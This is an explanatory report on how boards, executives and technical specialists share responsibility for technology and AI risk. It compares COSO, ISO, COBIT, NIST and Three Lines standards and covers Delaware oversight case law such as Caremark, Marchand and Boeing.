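# Board, executive and specialist responsibility for technology risk, and its application to AI developers

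## What is technology risk, and who in a company deals with it?

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all the risks to an organisation's objectives together, as part of setting and carrying out its strategy. A company that practises ERM compares the risks of a lawsuit, a currency loss, a factory fire and a computer failure, instead of leaving each to a department with its own budget and standard of seriousness. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), a widely used framework, stresses that ERM is not a department.

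Technology risk is the chance of harm from the systems, software and data that an organisation builds or depends on, and it includes information security risk. In OSFI's *Technology and Cyber Risk Management* (2022), the Canadian financial regulator's guideline for banks and insurers, the term covers break-ins and inadequate or failing systems, as well as the people and processes around those systems. According to *Understanding B-13* (2024), a guide to the same rules by the law firm Torys, it includes any IT failure, data incident or cyber incident.

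The most familiar example is a security hole, where a flaw in a program lets an intruder copy customers' records. Technology can also fail without an attack, as when a bank moves its accounts to a new computer system over a weekend and finds on Monday that customers cannot log in. A fault can also make a product unsafe. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of water treatment, where a fault in how chemical valves and pumps interact could endanger lives. OSFI's definition refers to financial loss and damage to reputation, which are harms to the institution itself. The people who drink the water are outside the company, and a firm that counts only its own losses will undervalue their safety. The NIST guide also lists artificial intelligence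 among the technologies that increasingly affect enterprise risk, and recommends managing it alongside security and privacy.

### Specialists, executives and directors

Suppose a company earns most of its revenue from a website where travellers book hotel rooms. An engineer finds a flaw that would let an outsider read and alter customers' payment records. To fix it, the company would have to rebuild the database and close the site for a week.

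The engineer belongs to a specialist team, the staff with technical knowledge of a risk. Specialists can spend their whole week on a few systems, so they understand how the flaw works, how hard an attack would be and which repairs would work. They can usually make small fixes without approval, but they don't know how a week without bookings would affect the company's loan agreements, and they don't have the authority to close the site.

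Executives are the chief executive and the other senior managers who run the company and answer to the board. Titles vary, but the law firm Osborne Clarke describes a common division in its summary of guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator. The chief information officer (CIO) is in charge of information technology strategy and managing technology risks, and the chief information security officer (CISO) is in charge of protecting information. Some companies also have a chief risk officer (CRO), who leads the ERM programme, puts risks from every division on a common scale and reports the largest to the other senior executives. Executives can spend money, move staff and stop projects. They work full time, but a flaw in one system competes for their attention with sales, hiring and suppliers. They also have different priorities. The CIO is responsible for keeping the booking site running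 and the CISO for keeping intruders out, so a week's shutdown looks worse to the CIO than to the CISO.

The board consists of the directors who govern the company. It can replace the chief executive, approve or reject a strategy, and set limits on risk, but it has little time. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports National Association of Corporate Directors survey results in which independent directors' work rose from under 250 hours a year to more than 300 over a decade. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) found lower averages of 242 hours at public companies and 148 at private ones. Boards of large and mid-sized American listed companies average about ten members, so even on the higher figure the whole board works about 3,000 hours a year, roughly as much as one and a half full-time employees. In those hours it must cover strategy, accounts, executive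 pay and acquisitions as well as technology.

### Doing, owning, overseeing and assuring

People in companies use "responsible" for several different roles in handling a risk, and the booking flaw shows why that causes trouble. The engineer writes the repair and the CISO's staff watch for intruders in the meantime, but neither owns the risk. A risk owner is the named person with the authority to manage a particular risk and the duty to answer for it. At the booking company, that person is the CIO. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a later NIST report, distinguishes the owner from a risk manager, who may run and monitor the chosen response on the owner's behalf.

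Oversight means setting limits, questioning the people who manage a risk and making sure they fix problems, without managing the risk oneself. For example, a director can oversee a database repair by asking why it will take a week. Redesigning the database would be managing the risk, and the director would then find it hard to judge the design.

Assurance is an independent check that controls exist and work as managers report. Internal auditors, employees whose job is to examine the company's own operations, might test whether the repair closed the hole. The engineer who wrote the repair cannot give that assurance, because people overlook their own mistakes and have reasons not to look hard for them. OSFI applies the same principle inside engineering teams, where no one person should be able to write, authorise and release the same change.

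The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) separates these roles, but companies do not always keep them apart. The IIA's briefing *What Boards Need to Know About ERM Oversight* (2026) reports that 34% of heads of internal audit in a North American study also ran their organisation's ERM programme in 2025. A director who asks one of these audit heads whether the programme works is asking the person who runs it. Quinn and colleagues suggest a modest remedy in the 2025 report, a chart that names who is responsible for the work in each activity, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform.

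Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome. People who delegate work keep that duty because they still choose who does the work, set the budget and settle conflicts between that person's requests and other departments'. If the CISO asks for a shutdown and the chief executive refuses, the CISO cannot sensibly answer for the refusal. And if accountability moved down with every task, it would end up with the engineer, who has the least control. So OSFI holds a bank's senior management accountable for directing technology operations while expecting it to assign responsibility to officers such as a CIO or CISO. NC State's *Board Oversight of Risks*, which draws on 2024 survey data, finds that most boards delegate risk oversight to a committee, usually the audit committee, though the full board remains ultimately responsible. Each director also has separate legal duties. Delegates must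 still answer for their own work, as the CISO does to the chief executive for the quality of the security team's advice.

### Risk appetite and escalation

Running a booking site always involves some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Risk appetite is the type and amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its objectives. Senior leaders set it in broad terms, and managers turn it into narrower limits called risk tolerances. In their 2023 guide, Quinn and colleagues give the example of a university that has no appetite for losing sensitive data but tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10% of students' laptops, provided students are not allowed to store sensitive data on them. The university accepts these losses because preventing them would probably cost more than the laptops.

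NC State reports that only about a quarter of organisations outside financial services have formally stated their risk appetite. Even a written statement can fail to guide people when they need it. Quinn and colleagues give an example of a tolerance for an internet provider, which requires staff to apply security patches without reducing availability below the level promised to customers. This works when patches are quick. Under such a rule, the booking company would breach the availability requirement by repairing the flaw now and the patching requirement by leaving it, and an engineer has no authority to decide which requirement matters more.

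At that point the engineer needs to escalate, which means passing a problem or decision to someone with more authority when a set condition arises. Escalation works best if the company sets the condition beforehand, because a manager who decides case by case whether to trouble the chief executive will often find a reason to wait. At the booking company, any repair that needs more than four hours offline might go to the chief executive, and any flaw that could cost the company over $100 million might go to the board. OSFI lists such escalation triggers among the elements of a bank's incident procedures. The company then has to pass the decision back down. In the process that Quinn and colleagues describe in 2025, risk officers propose a plan, senior management makes the final decision, and the risk owners at lower levels must be told in good time.

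### Deciding on the shutdown

It is high season, and the site earns $7 million a week. A week's closure in three months would cost only $3 million. The security team estimates a 2% to 10% chance that someone will exploit the flaw before then, and the finance department estimates that a successful attack would cost $150 million in refunds, legal claims and lost customers.

Risk managers commonly calculate exposure by multiplying the likelihood of an event by its cost. Waiting saves the company $4 million, but a successful attack would cost it $150 million. At a 2% chance of attack, waiting adds an expected loss of $3 million, so it is slightly cheaper. At 10%, it adds $15 million, far more than it saves. The two choices break even at 4 ÷ 150, or about 2.7%, which is within the security team's range. The decision therefore depends on a probability that only specialists can estimate, and they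 cannot estimate it precisely. Comparing expected losses is also not enough if the company has $120 million in reserve. A successful attack would then bankrupt it, and whether to accept a small chance of bankruptcy to save $4 million depends on the company's risk appetite.

The booking company has choices besides closing now and waiting. In the 2025 report, Quinn and colleagues list four responses to a risk: accept it, transfer it, mitigate it or avoid it. The company could accept the risk and monitor it. It could transfer some of the risk by buying insurance, which would pay part of the bill but would not win back customers' trust. It could mitigate the risk by switching off the feature that exposes the records until the quiet season, or avoid it by no longer holding payment records. Each level of the company has its own part in choosing among these.

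| Level | What it decides | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer and security team | How serious the flaw is, and which repairs and stopgaps would hold | Which flaws to report, to whom and how fast |
| CIO (risk owner), with the CISO | Which plan to recommend, and whether it needs a higher decision | How an attack would work, how long the repair takes, how sure the team is |
| CRO | Whether the risk fits the company's appetite, and how it ranks beside other risks | Likelihood and cost as ranges, with the assumptions behind them |
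| Chief executive | Whether and when to close the site | The price of each option, the worst case, and any disagreement between CIO and CISO |
| Board | Beforehand, how large a loss the company may risk; now, whether to allow an exception | That the worst case exceeds its limit, which options management rejected, and the repair date |
| Internal audit | Whether the repair works as managers report | The plan, the test results and the system itself |

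If the engineer has nobody to tell, or expects blame for telling, the flaw remains unfixed and everyone higher up believes the system is sound. Without a CISO or CRO to estimate what the danger could cost, the chief executive has to compare a technical memo with a sales forecast, and the forecast's $7 million is much easier to believe. The 2025 NIST report warns of overconfidence here, meaning unreasonably low estimates of how likely an attack is.

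If no executive below the board has authority over both sales and security, the dispute either waits for directors, who may not meet for weeks and cannot tell a good repair plan from a poor one, or ends when a middle manager quietly puts the repair off. Without an active board, a chief executive whose bonus depends on the season's sales can risk the whole company on the 2% estimate without being questioned. And if no one checks the work afterwards, the company may lose its week of revenue and still have the security hole. This last failure is probably common, since Quinn and colleagues observe in their 2023 guide that organisations usually do little analysis after putting a control in place to find out whether the risk has fallen to an acceptable level.

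Even when a company has filled every post, the specialists who understand the risk lack the authority to trade it off against the company's other aims, and the directors who have that authority depend on others for the facts. The information also tends to get worse as it passes up to them. Quinn and colleagues note that much of technology risk has no standard measures, that people often judge it by instinct and experience, and that the data reaching senior managers is often either a vague map of risks or too bulky to use. Sending directors all the data would not help, because they don't have time to go through it.

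At the booking company, the CRO's staff might reduce the flaw to "low likelihood, high impact" and show it to the board as one amber square among forty. A director looking at that square won't know that waiting is worthwhile at one end of the security team's range but not at the other, unless an executive includes this in the report or the director thinks to ask.

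## What do risk management standards assign to boards, executives and specialists?

Several published standards offer companies a way to divide the work of managing risk. Associations of accountants and auditors wrote some of them, and international standards bodies and NIST wrote others. Nearly all are voluntary, but outsiders use them to judge companies. American listed companies, for example, typically rely on COSO's internal control framework to show that they comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on financial reporting. Securities law doesn't expressly require them to use that framework, as Radical Compliance's *COSO Yanks Draft Governance Framework* points out. The regulator cited it as one good example.

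In all the standards, boards oversee risk and executives manage it. The standards differ on who sets the limit on risk, and most contain little about the engineers and security staff who understand a technology best.

### Who sets the limit on risk

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is a joint body of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Under its 2017 enterprise risk management (ERM) framework, management holds overall responsibility for managing risk. In this framework, the board reviews, challenges and concurs with management on strategy, risk appetite, large decisions such as mergers and capital allocation, and the company's response to sharp changes in its performance or overall mix of risks. The board also approves executives' incentives and pay.

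"Concurring" means that management proposes how much risk to accept and the board responds. Suppose executives at the hotel-booking company, which has $120 million in reserve, want to accept possible losses of up to $150 million. The directors can challenge that figure and refuse to agree to it, but the discussion starts from a number the executives chose. The directors' power over pay may matter more, since they approve any seasonal bonus that would give the chief executive a reason to keep a flawed site open.

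The framework also covers risks that come from the choice of strategy. A strategy can conflict with the company's mission, and every strategy creates risks of its own. COSO considers these the two most significant causes of lost value. The booking company, for instance, could lose payment records only because it chose to keep them. An engineer can repair the database, but only executives and directors can reconsider whether the company should keep the records.

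The framework's 20 principles give specialists no role of their own. The first principle gives the board oversight of strategy. The other 19 all have "the organization" as their subject, including those on assessing how severe a risk is, ranking it against others and selecting a response. They do not specify whether the engineer, the CIO or the chief executive should do these things. COSO does suggest that directors ask whether all of management, and not only the chief risk officer, can explain how risk affected a particular decision.

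Many companies would probably fail to meet this standard. *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) reports on a global survey of risk professionals that COSO published this year. Only 7% said their organisation had fully integrated enterprise risk management (ERM) into strategic decisions, and more than half said colleagues still saw it mainly as a compliance or assurance function. Some 98% wanted ERM to play a more strategic role, as might be expected of people who run such programmes.

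ISO 31000, the general risk guideline of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), splits accountability more plainly. According to the summary by the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), top management is accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies are accountable for overseeing it. If intruders exploited the booking flaw, the chief executive would have to answer for leaving it open, and the directors for whether they had asked about it. Under the guideline, organisations should also identify risk owners with both accountability and authority. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) applies to any organisation and any kind of risk, so it contains nothing specific to technology. A third edition, which will replace the 2018 text, is in preparation, and the comment period on a committee draft has closed, according to ISO's *Risk management* project page.

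The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which replaced its "three lines of defence" in 2020, covers specialists in more detail. The first line owns risks and runs the controls. The second line supplies expertise, monitors the first and challenges it where necessary. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance. At the booking company, the CIO and the engineers belong to the first line and the chief risk officer to the second. The CISO's staff may work in both, since they run their own defences and check other teams' work. The first two lines are both part of management, and the first line remains responsible for managing a risk even when a second-line specialist has advised on it.

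The model also has the governing body determine risk appetite, whereas COSO's 2017 framework has the board concur with management's proposal. COSO's draft *Corporate Governance Framework* (2025) falls in between, with a board that "reviews and approves" the appetite. The wording differs even though the Institute of Internal Auditors is one of COSO's five sponsors. In practice the difference may be small, because directors who determine an appetite will usually begin with figures from management. But it affects who has to act when no one has written an appetite down. A board that is supposed to determine the appetite is at fault for the gap, whereas directors who only concur can reasonably reply that management never brought them a proposal.

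### Standards written for technology

ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, publish ISO/IEC 38500, a short standard on governing information technology. The third edition appeared in 2024. Under its central model, the governing body evaluates the organisation's present and future use of IT, directs the preparation of plans and policies, and monitors whether managers follow them and get results. Directors at the booking company might evaluate whether to keep a payment database, direct the CIO to plan its replacement, and check progress every quarter. They may delegate authority over parts of this to managers, but the 2015 edition stated explicitly that the governing body cannot delegate its accountability for the use of IT.

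COBIT 2019, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, builds on the same three verbs in far more detail. It has 40 objectives, five for governance and 35 for management. The governance objective "Ensured Risk Optimization" makes the board responsible for keeping technology risk within the company's appetite and tolerance. Of the general standards, COBIT comes closest to setting out specialists' duties. Under the management objective "Managed Risk", staff collect data on incidents and weaknesses, analyse the risks, maintain a profile of them, explain them to decision-makers, and plan and carry out responses.

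COBIT and COSO's framework are meant to work together. *Technology's Role in Enterprise Risk Management* (Bayuk, 2018) compares COSO's framework with COBIT 5, the edition before COBIT 2019. Bayuk, who represented ISACA on a COSO advisory committee, describes COSO's framework as the higher-level one, covering every type of risk, while COBIT gives technology staff the detail they need to apply it. In practice, technology plans often don't fit the company's strategy, because they tend to start from goals such as cutting costs or moving to new infrastructure. For example, a company might outsource its programmers to save money when its plan to give customers a smoother service depends on those programmers working closely together.

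Bayuk also gives technology specialists a task that the other standards leave out, protecting the integrity of all the company's risk information. Bayuk's reason is that risk analysts often download spreadsheets from many separate systems and match up the records with translation tables they make themselves. If the tables are wrong, the totals that reach the board will be wrong too, whether they concern computer failures or currency losses. Protecting this information is a sensible use of the specialists' skills, and it would give directors a reason to hear from them even in a quarter without a security incident.

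Version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, was released in February 2024 and added a Govern function. Under this function, the organisation's leadership is responsible and accountable for cybersecurity risk. The organisation should also define roles and authorities, make sure people understand them, and enforce them, and it should have statements of risk appetite and tolerance. The framework leaves each company to decide who produces these outcomes. "Leadership" could mean the directors, the chief executive or both, so a company can adopt the framework in full while its board and chief executive each believe the other is responsible.

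*Managing Cyber Risk in a Digital Age* (Galligan, Herrygers and Rau, 2019), COSO's guidance on cyber risk, is more specific about roles. It recommends a cyber risk team, usually led by the CIO or CISO, with senior managers such as the general counsel and the heads of finance, risk and operations as its other members. The team assesses threats across the company, writes a security plan, prepares the budget for it and reports to the board. The board oversees the strategy, its execution and the company's public disclosures, and can compare the company's defences and disclosures with those of its competitors. The guidance also cites a Deloitte survey of 500 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, 49% of whom reported that cybersecurity was on the board's agenda at least quarterly.

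### Additions for artificial intelligence

Standards bodies have mostly extended their existing documents to cover AI. ISO/IEC 38507, from 2022, applies the principles of ISO/IEC 38500 to an organisation's use of AI. The governing body remains accountable for that use, including decisions the organisation has handed to software.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Outside auditors can certify a company against it. The standard requires top management to set the AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, whereas many definitions of technology risk cover only losses to the company. The standard's annex includes a process for reporting concerns about an AI system.

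The Govern function of NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework assigns executive leadership responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The framework lists the board, senior leadership and management among those who govern AI, but gives the board no separate duties.

COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett et al., 2026) on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. It is for companies that use generative AI in ordinary business, such as matching invoices, summarising contracts or drafting emails, and does not cover the training of new models. It explains what each of the 17 principles in COSO's 2013 internal control framework requires when software gives answers that vary and can be wrong while sounding confident.

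The board must be able to see where the company uses generative AI and what could go wrong. A committee drawn from legal, compliance, IT, risk management and business operations approves high-impact uses and passes relevant information to the directors. Oversight bodies should be able to challenge assumptions, request independent validation and direct corrective action, which is a much stronger role than concurring. Below them, each tool has a named owner who has authority to change it and is accountable for the results. Emett also recommends a chart showing who is responsible for items such as prompts and the data sets a system retrieves its answers from.

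The main rule for specialists is that staff who configure an AI system should not also approve its output. In one example, a company's software matches accounting records, posts an entry automatically only when its confidence in the match exceeds a set threshold, and sends the rest to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and entries are then sampled to confirm that they are still accurate. An engineer could make the change in a minute, but Emett treats it as a question of authority because lowering the threshold would let the software post more entries that no one has checked.

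The weak point is the vendor, because most companies get generative AI from one that can update a model without the customer noticing. The customer's named owner is then accountable for a system that someone else has changed. Emett suggests requiring vendors to notify customers and having each update independently checked, but a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get these protections.

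### How 24 principles for boards became 12

COSO has also tried to write down what boards should do in general, but its first attempt failed. On 27 May 2025 it published a draft governance framework, developed with the National Association of Corporate Directors and the accounting firm PwC. The draft had 24 principles covering directors, executives and specialists, each with several "points of focus" describing good practice. Under the point on technology risk, executives set up the governance structures, which might include a risk committee from several departments, and the board monitors whether they work. Under another, executives define when staff must escalate matters such as illegal acts and cybersecurity incidents, and review that process every year. For companies that wanted to go further, the draft suggested a report on risk at every board meeting and a list of 10 to 15 key risks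 in the directors' papers.

Business groups objected to the draft within a month. *Joint Letter Requesting Extension of Comment Period to COSO Corporate Governance Framework* (Morrison and Washington, 2025), whose signatories included the Business Roundtable, Nasdaq and the National Association of Manufacturers, called the draft too granular and prescriptive. It warned that the draft could conflict with state corporate law and that it extended into day-to-day management. It also objected to the draft's invitation to outsiders to assess a company's governance. The complaint about the draft's language was fair, because the draft described the points of focus as optional but phrased them as plain statements of what boards and executives do, which read like rules. The complaint that companies and governance professionals had too little say is harder to assess, since Washington had a seat on the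 draft's advisory council.

COSO withdrew the draft on 16 July, seven weeks after publishing it. *COSO Withdraws Draft Corporate Governance Framework* (Morrison, 2025) attributes the decision to extensive feedback and to changing regulatory and economic conditions. COSO's statement also cited a recent federal law that it said significantly changed corporate reporting and planning. Radical Compliance found this puzzling because the law dealt mainly with taxes, health spending and deportations. It wondered whether critics had feared that audit firms would turn the draft's points of focus into a checklist.

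The feedback is a better-supported explanation for COSO's change of approach than the federal law. Protiviti's *COSO's guiding principles for board oversight*, written by a consultant who advised on the project, says that COSO tried a granular approach in 2025, learned of its problems from the responses, and moved from a formal framework to a looser set of principles. It does not give the federal law as a reason for the change.

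The replacement was published on 31 March 2026 and has 12 principles. COSO (2026) calls it "directional and illustrative, not prescriptive". Each principle is a single sentence with an explanation and examples, including some of how management can keep the board informed. Under the principle on technology and data, as Protiviti summarizes it, the board ensures that the company manages both according to its strategy and risk appetite, and uses them to improve performance and resilience. Under the principle on risk management, the board oversees the company's approach, including management's own monitoring and assurance. "Ensure" is too strong a word in the technology principle, because a board meets only a few times a year. Directors can ask for evidence that managers are handling technology well, but they could guarantee it only by managing the technology themselves.

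Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, stresses the practical questions that directors and managers can take from the new text on subjects such as AI and cybersecurity. These may well be more useful in a boardroom than the draft's 24 principles and their points of focus. However, no company can fail to comply with the new text, which Protiviti notes is neither a mandate nor a basis for attestation, the formal opinion an auditor gives. Its 12 principles also cover only the board, so none of them directly replaces the draft's provisions on what executives and specialists owe each other.

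| Standard | Board | Executives | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSO, ERM framework (2017) | Reviews, challenges and concurs on strategy and risk appetite | Hold overall responsibility for managing risk | No separate role in the 20 principles |
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Accountable for overseeing risk management | Accountable for managing risk | Can be risk owners if they have the authority |
| ISO/IEC 38500 (2024) | Evaluates, directs and monitors the use of IT | Carry out the board's direction under delegated authority | No separate role |
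| COBIT 2019 | Keeps technology risk within appetite and tolerance | Run the management objectives, including the one for risk | Collect data, analyse risks, maintain the risk profile |
| Three Lines Model (2020) | Determines risk appetite and oversees | Direct the first and second lines | Own risks, or advise and challenge; internal audit gives assurance |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) | Part of an undefined "leadership" | Part of an undefined "leadership" | Roles that each company must define |
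| ISO/IEC 38507 (2022) and 42001 (2023) | Accountable for the organisation's use of AI | Set AI policy and assign responsibilities | Assess effects on people; can report concerns |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | One of several bodies that govern AI | Take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | Test and evaluate systems |
| Emett, generative AI guidance (2026) | Sees AI uses and risks; can direct corrections | Approve high-impact uses through a committee | Configure systems without approving their output |
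| COSO, 12 board principles (2026) | Ensures sound management of technology and data; oversees risk management | Keep the board informed | No separate role in the 12 principles |

### Stopping a project

The standards mostly do not settle who can halt a dangerous project. Under COSO's 2017 framework, the board reviews capital allocations, so it can refuse money for a new data centre, but a software release that needs no new money may never reach the board. COSO's withdrawn draft gave the board final authority over "significant matters", which leaves someone in management to decide what is significant.

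NIST's AI framework goes furthest in principle. It states that if an AI system is causing severe harm or presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. It also calls for organisations to assign responsibility for switching off systems that behave in unintended ways. But it doesn't specify which post should hold that responsibility, so a company could assign it to someone who is also responsible for launching the product on time.

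Preset conditions can make up for some of this. Emett advises companies to decide in advance which measurements will trigger retraining, reconfiguration or a return to an earlier version. In one of the guidance's cases, a legal department used generative AI to find clauses in suppliers' contracts that let a party end the deal at will. Quarterly monitoring showed that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had worsened the results, and the team went back to the earlier version within 24 hours without needing to involve a director. This was an easy case because the decline was measurable, an earlier version existed and going back to it cost little. Cancelling a product launch is harder in all three respects.

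Emett would tie the owner's performance objectives to accuracy, safety and compliance, but also to adoption rates. An owner whose targets are mostly about adoption is worse off if they stop a tool, even if the responsibility chart gives them the authority to do so. Boards approve only the most senior executives' pay, so they would have to ask how the company rewards the people further down who make these decisions.

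### Reaching the board without going through executives

Internal auditors have the clearest route to the board. The Three Lines Model makes them accountable to the governing body, and COSO's draft gave them a direct reporting line to the audit committee. Chief risk officers come next, because under the draft they would have direct access to the board or one of its committees even if they reported to the chief executive or another senior manager. This access helps only where the post exists, and an NC State survey quoted in the draft found that about half of organisations had named one person to lead risk management.

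A CISO's position is weaker. Galligan and colleagues have a cyber risk team of senior managers report to the board, so a CISO who believes that the chief financial officer has underfunded a repair would report to directors as part of a group that includes the chief financial officer. The Three Lines Model allows, but does not require, a company to give second-line specialists a primary reporting line to the governing body, which would make them independent even of the most senior executives.

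Engineers depend on the escalation rules their company has written. Under the 2013 internal control framework, as KPMG's *The COSO 2013 Framework* (2017) summarises it, management establishes reporting lines with board oversight. Executives therefore design the route for complaints about executives, and directors may not learn that it runs through the chief executive's office unless they ask to see it. COSO's draft tried to address this in its principle on compliance, which combined independent access to the board with protection from retaliation for employees who report concerns. The principle covers an engineer who has seen a breach of law or company policy, but it is less clear that it covers one who only thinks the estimated chance of an attack is too low, as might have happened at the booking company.

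The compromise that best fits the standards is to let the heads of security, risk and audit speak to directors directly, and to give everyone else an escalation rule that the board has read. Giving every specialist direct access would not work, because part-time directors cannot hear every dispute over a software patch and executives will struggle to manage staff who routinely go over their heads.

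### How much directors must understand

COSO's advisers have asked for technical competence on boards for more than a decade. While COSO was revising its internal control framework, one member of its advisory council told an accounting conference that directors and senior managers needed competence in technology (FM magazine, *Technology guidance abundant in COSO internal control proposal*). Galligan and colleagues say boards must develop or acquire cybersecurity expertise, or find advisers who have it. They cite research showing that the share of public companies with technology-focused directors had grown from 10% to 17% in six years.

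The more recent texts require less of directors. In Protiviti's summary of the 12 principles, the principle on board composition calls for directors to offer "a diverse set of skills and backgrounds" but does not single out technology. Emett warns that "assigning ownership without capability invites failure", sets out training for ordinary staff, engineers and managers, and advises companies to recruit people who understand AI into audit, compliance and risk teams. That passage does not mention directors, although elsewhere the guidance calls for oversight bodies to have the capacity to challenge assumptions.

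Hiring advisers is reasonable for most boards, since no group of ten people can include an expert on every technology. But someone still has to decide when to call the adviser in, and what to do when the adviser and the CISO disagree. A director can make these decisions without knowing how a database works. At the booking company, the right choice depended on where the chance of an attack fell within the security team's range. A director can find the part of the problem that needs the board by asking which uncertain number would change the decision and how the specialists arrived at it. No standard in the table describes that level of understanding or suggests how a company might test for it.

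AI may make the requirement harder to meet. Emett expects companies to stop judging AI controls as pass or fail and instead set acceptable ranges for several measures at once, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability and how fast a model changes. Directors who now agree to one statement of risk appetite would then have to judge whether half a dozen technical limits, some of which conflict, together keep risk at a level the company can accept.

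## What does the law require of directors?

Directors must meet their legal duties, whereas following COSO's principles is voluntary. For most large American companies, these duties come from Delaware law, since about two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. Delaware's courts require much less of directors than the standards recommend. A board must make an honest effort to learn about serious dangers and must not knowingly disregard them. Regulators in Europe, New York and elsewhere have gone further by requiring boards to do specific tasks, such as approving a security plan or a budget.

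### Caremark and the duty to have a reporting system

Directors of a Delaware company owe it a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and act prudently, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act honestly in its interest. A breach of either duty harms the company, so shareholders sue on its behalf in a derivative suit, and any money they win goes to the company.

For decades, directors who knew nothing of their employees' lawbreaking were unlikely to be held liable for it. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hold the directors of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers liable for their employees' antitrust violations, because directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run a system of "espionage". Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, read that precedent narrowly. Shareholders had accused the directors of Caremark, a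 health-care company, of failing to notice that employees were illegally paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court, reasoned that directors must satisfy themselves that the company has a system for bringing them accurate information in time to act on it. They did not need to know every detail of the business, and would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight.

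The state's Supreme Court adopted this reasoning ten years later in a case about AmSouth, a bank. Two men had used accounts at a Tennessee branch to run a Ponzi scheme, and the bank had failed to file the reports of suspicious activity that federal law required. It paid $50 million in fines and penalties. In *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) set out two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight. They may utterly fail to put any reporting system or controls in place, or they may have a system and consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. Either way, the shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

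AmSouth's directors had not breached the duty. The bank had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year, a compliance department of 19 people, and a security department under a former Secret Service agent. The audit committee reviewed the programme each quarter. Federal regulators, who were judging whether the programme worked, still found that it "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The court had to decide whether the directors had acted in good faith, and Holland upheld the dismissal because they had approved policies, delegated the work to specialists and relied on the specialists' periodic reports.

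### Risks central to the business

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) made it less safe for a board to assume that almost any reporting system would do, which had been a reasonable belief after *Stone*. Blue Bell, a Texas company that made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Inspectors had found problems at its plants for years, including condensation dripping into cartons. Managers knew that the company had ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the board's minutes for that year do not mention listeria, and the only news directors received about sanitation was that an outside audit had gone well.

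According to the shareholders' complaint, Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time for it at board meetings and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit as a complaint about how well Blue Bell's controls worked, but the Supreme Court reversed. The company had controls in its plants, but none of them connected to the board. Managers reported to the directors on general operations but, as a summary on JD Supra explains, decided whether those reports would cover food safety. The Supreme Court held that leaving this to managers' discretion was not enough for a "mission critical" compliance issue. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) concludes that a board that delegates compliance completely to management may have failed in its duty.

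The central risk is easy to identify at a company that sells one product, but a bank or a conglomerate has dozens of candidates, and *Marchand* gives its directors little help in choosing among them.

### Why shareholders rarely win

The ruling against Blue Bell's directors only allowed the suit to continue, and most oversight suits end before that point. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so shareholders must first show that the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because at least half of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. Shareholders must show this with specific facts before they can question witnesses. Their main source is the company's records, and in 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed what they can normally demand, largely to formal papers such as board minutes and presentations.

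Most large companies also have a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders have to prove that directors knowingly neglected their duty, not just that they tried and did it badly. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and defended the high bar by arguing that capable people would otherwise refuse to join boards. Judges have kept to that view. The *Delaware Business Litigation Report*, from the law firm Morris James, describes a 2023 ruling for the directors of the insurer ProAssurance as an example of why courts reserve these claims for extreme events.

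### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a false reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 it happened again on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

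Boeing had many safety specialists and internal review boards that examined safety problems, but the shareholders in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) alleged that this work did not reach the directors. The court had to accept their specific allegations as true at that stage. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. By their account, the internal review boards reported to managers, and employees had no channel for taking safety concerns to directors. Management mentioned safety to the board at its own discretion and usually in passing, while production schedules and sales were regular subjects.

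The court did not accept close regulation of Boeing by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a substitute for board oversight, because a company can satisfy its regulator without its board overseeing anything. It concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged that Boeing had no board-level system for safety.

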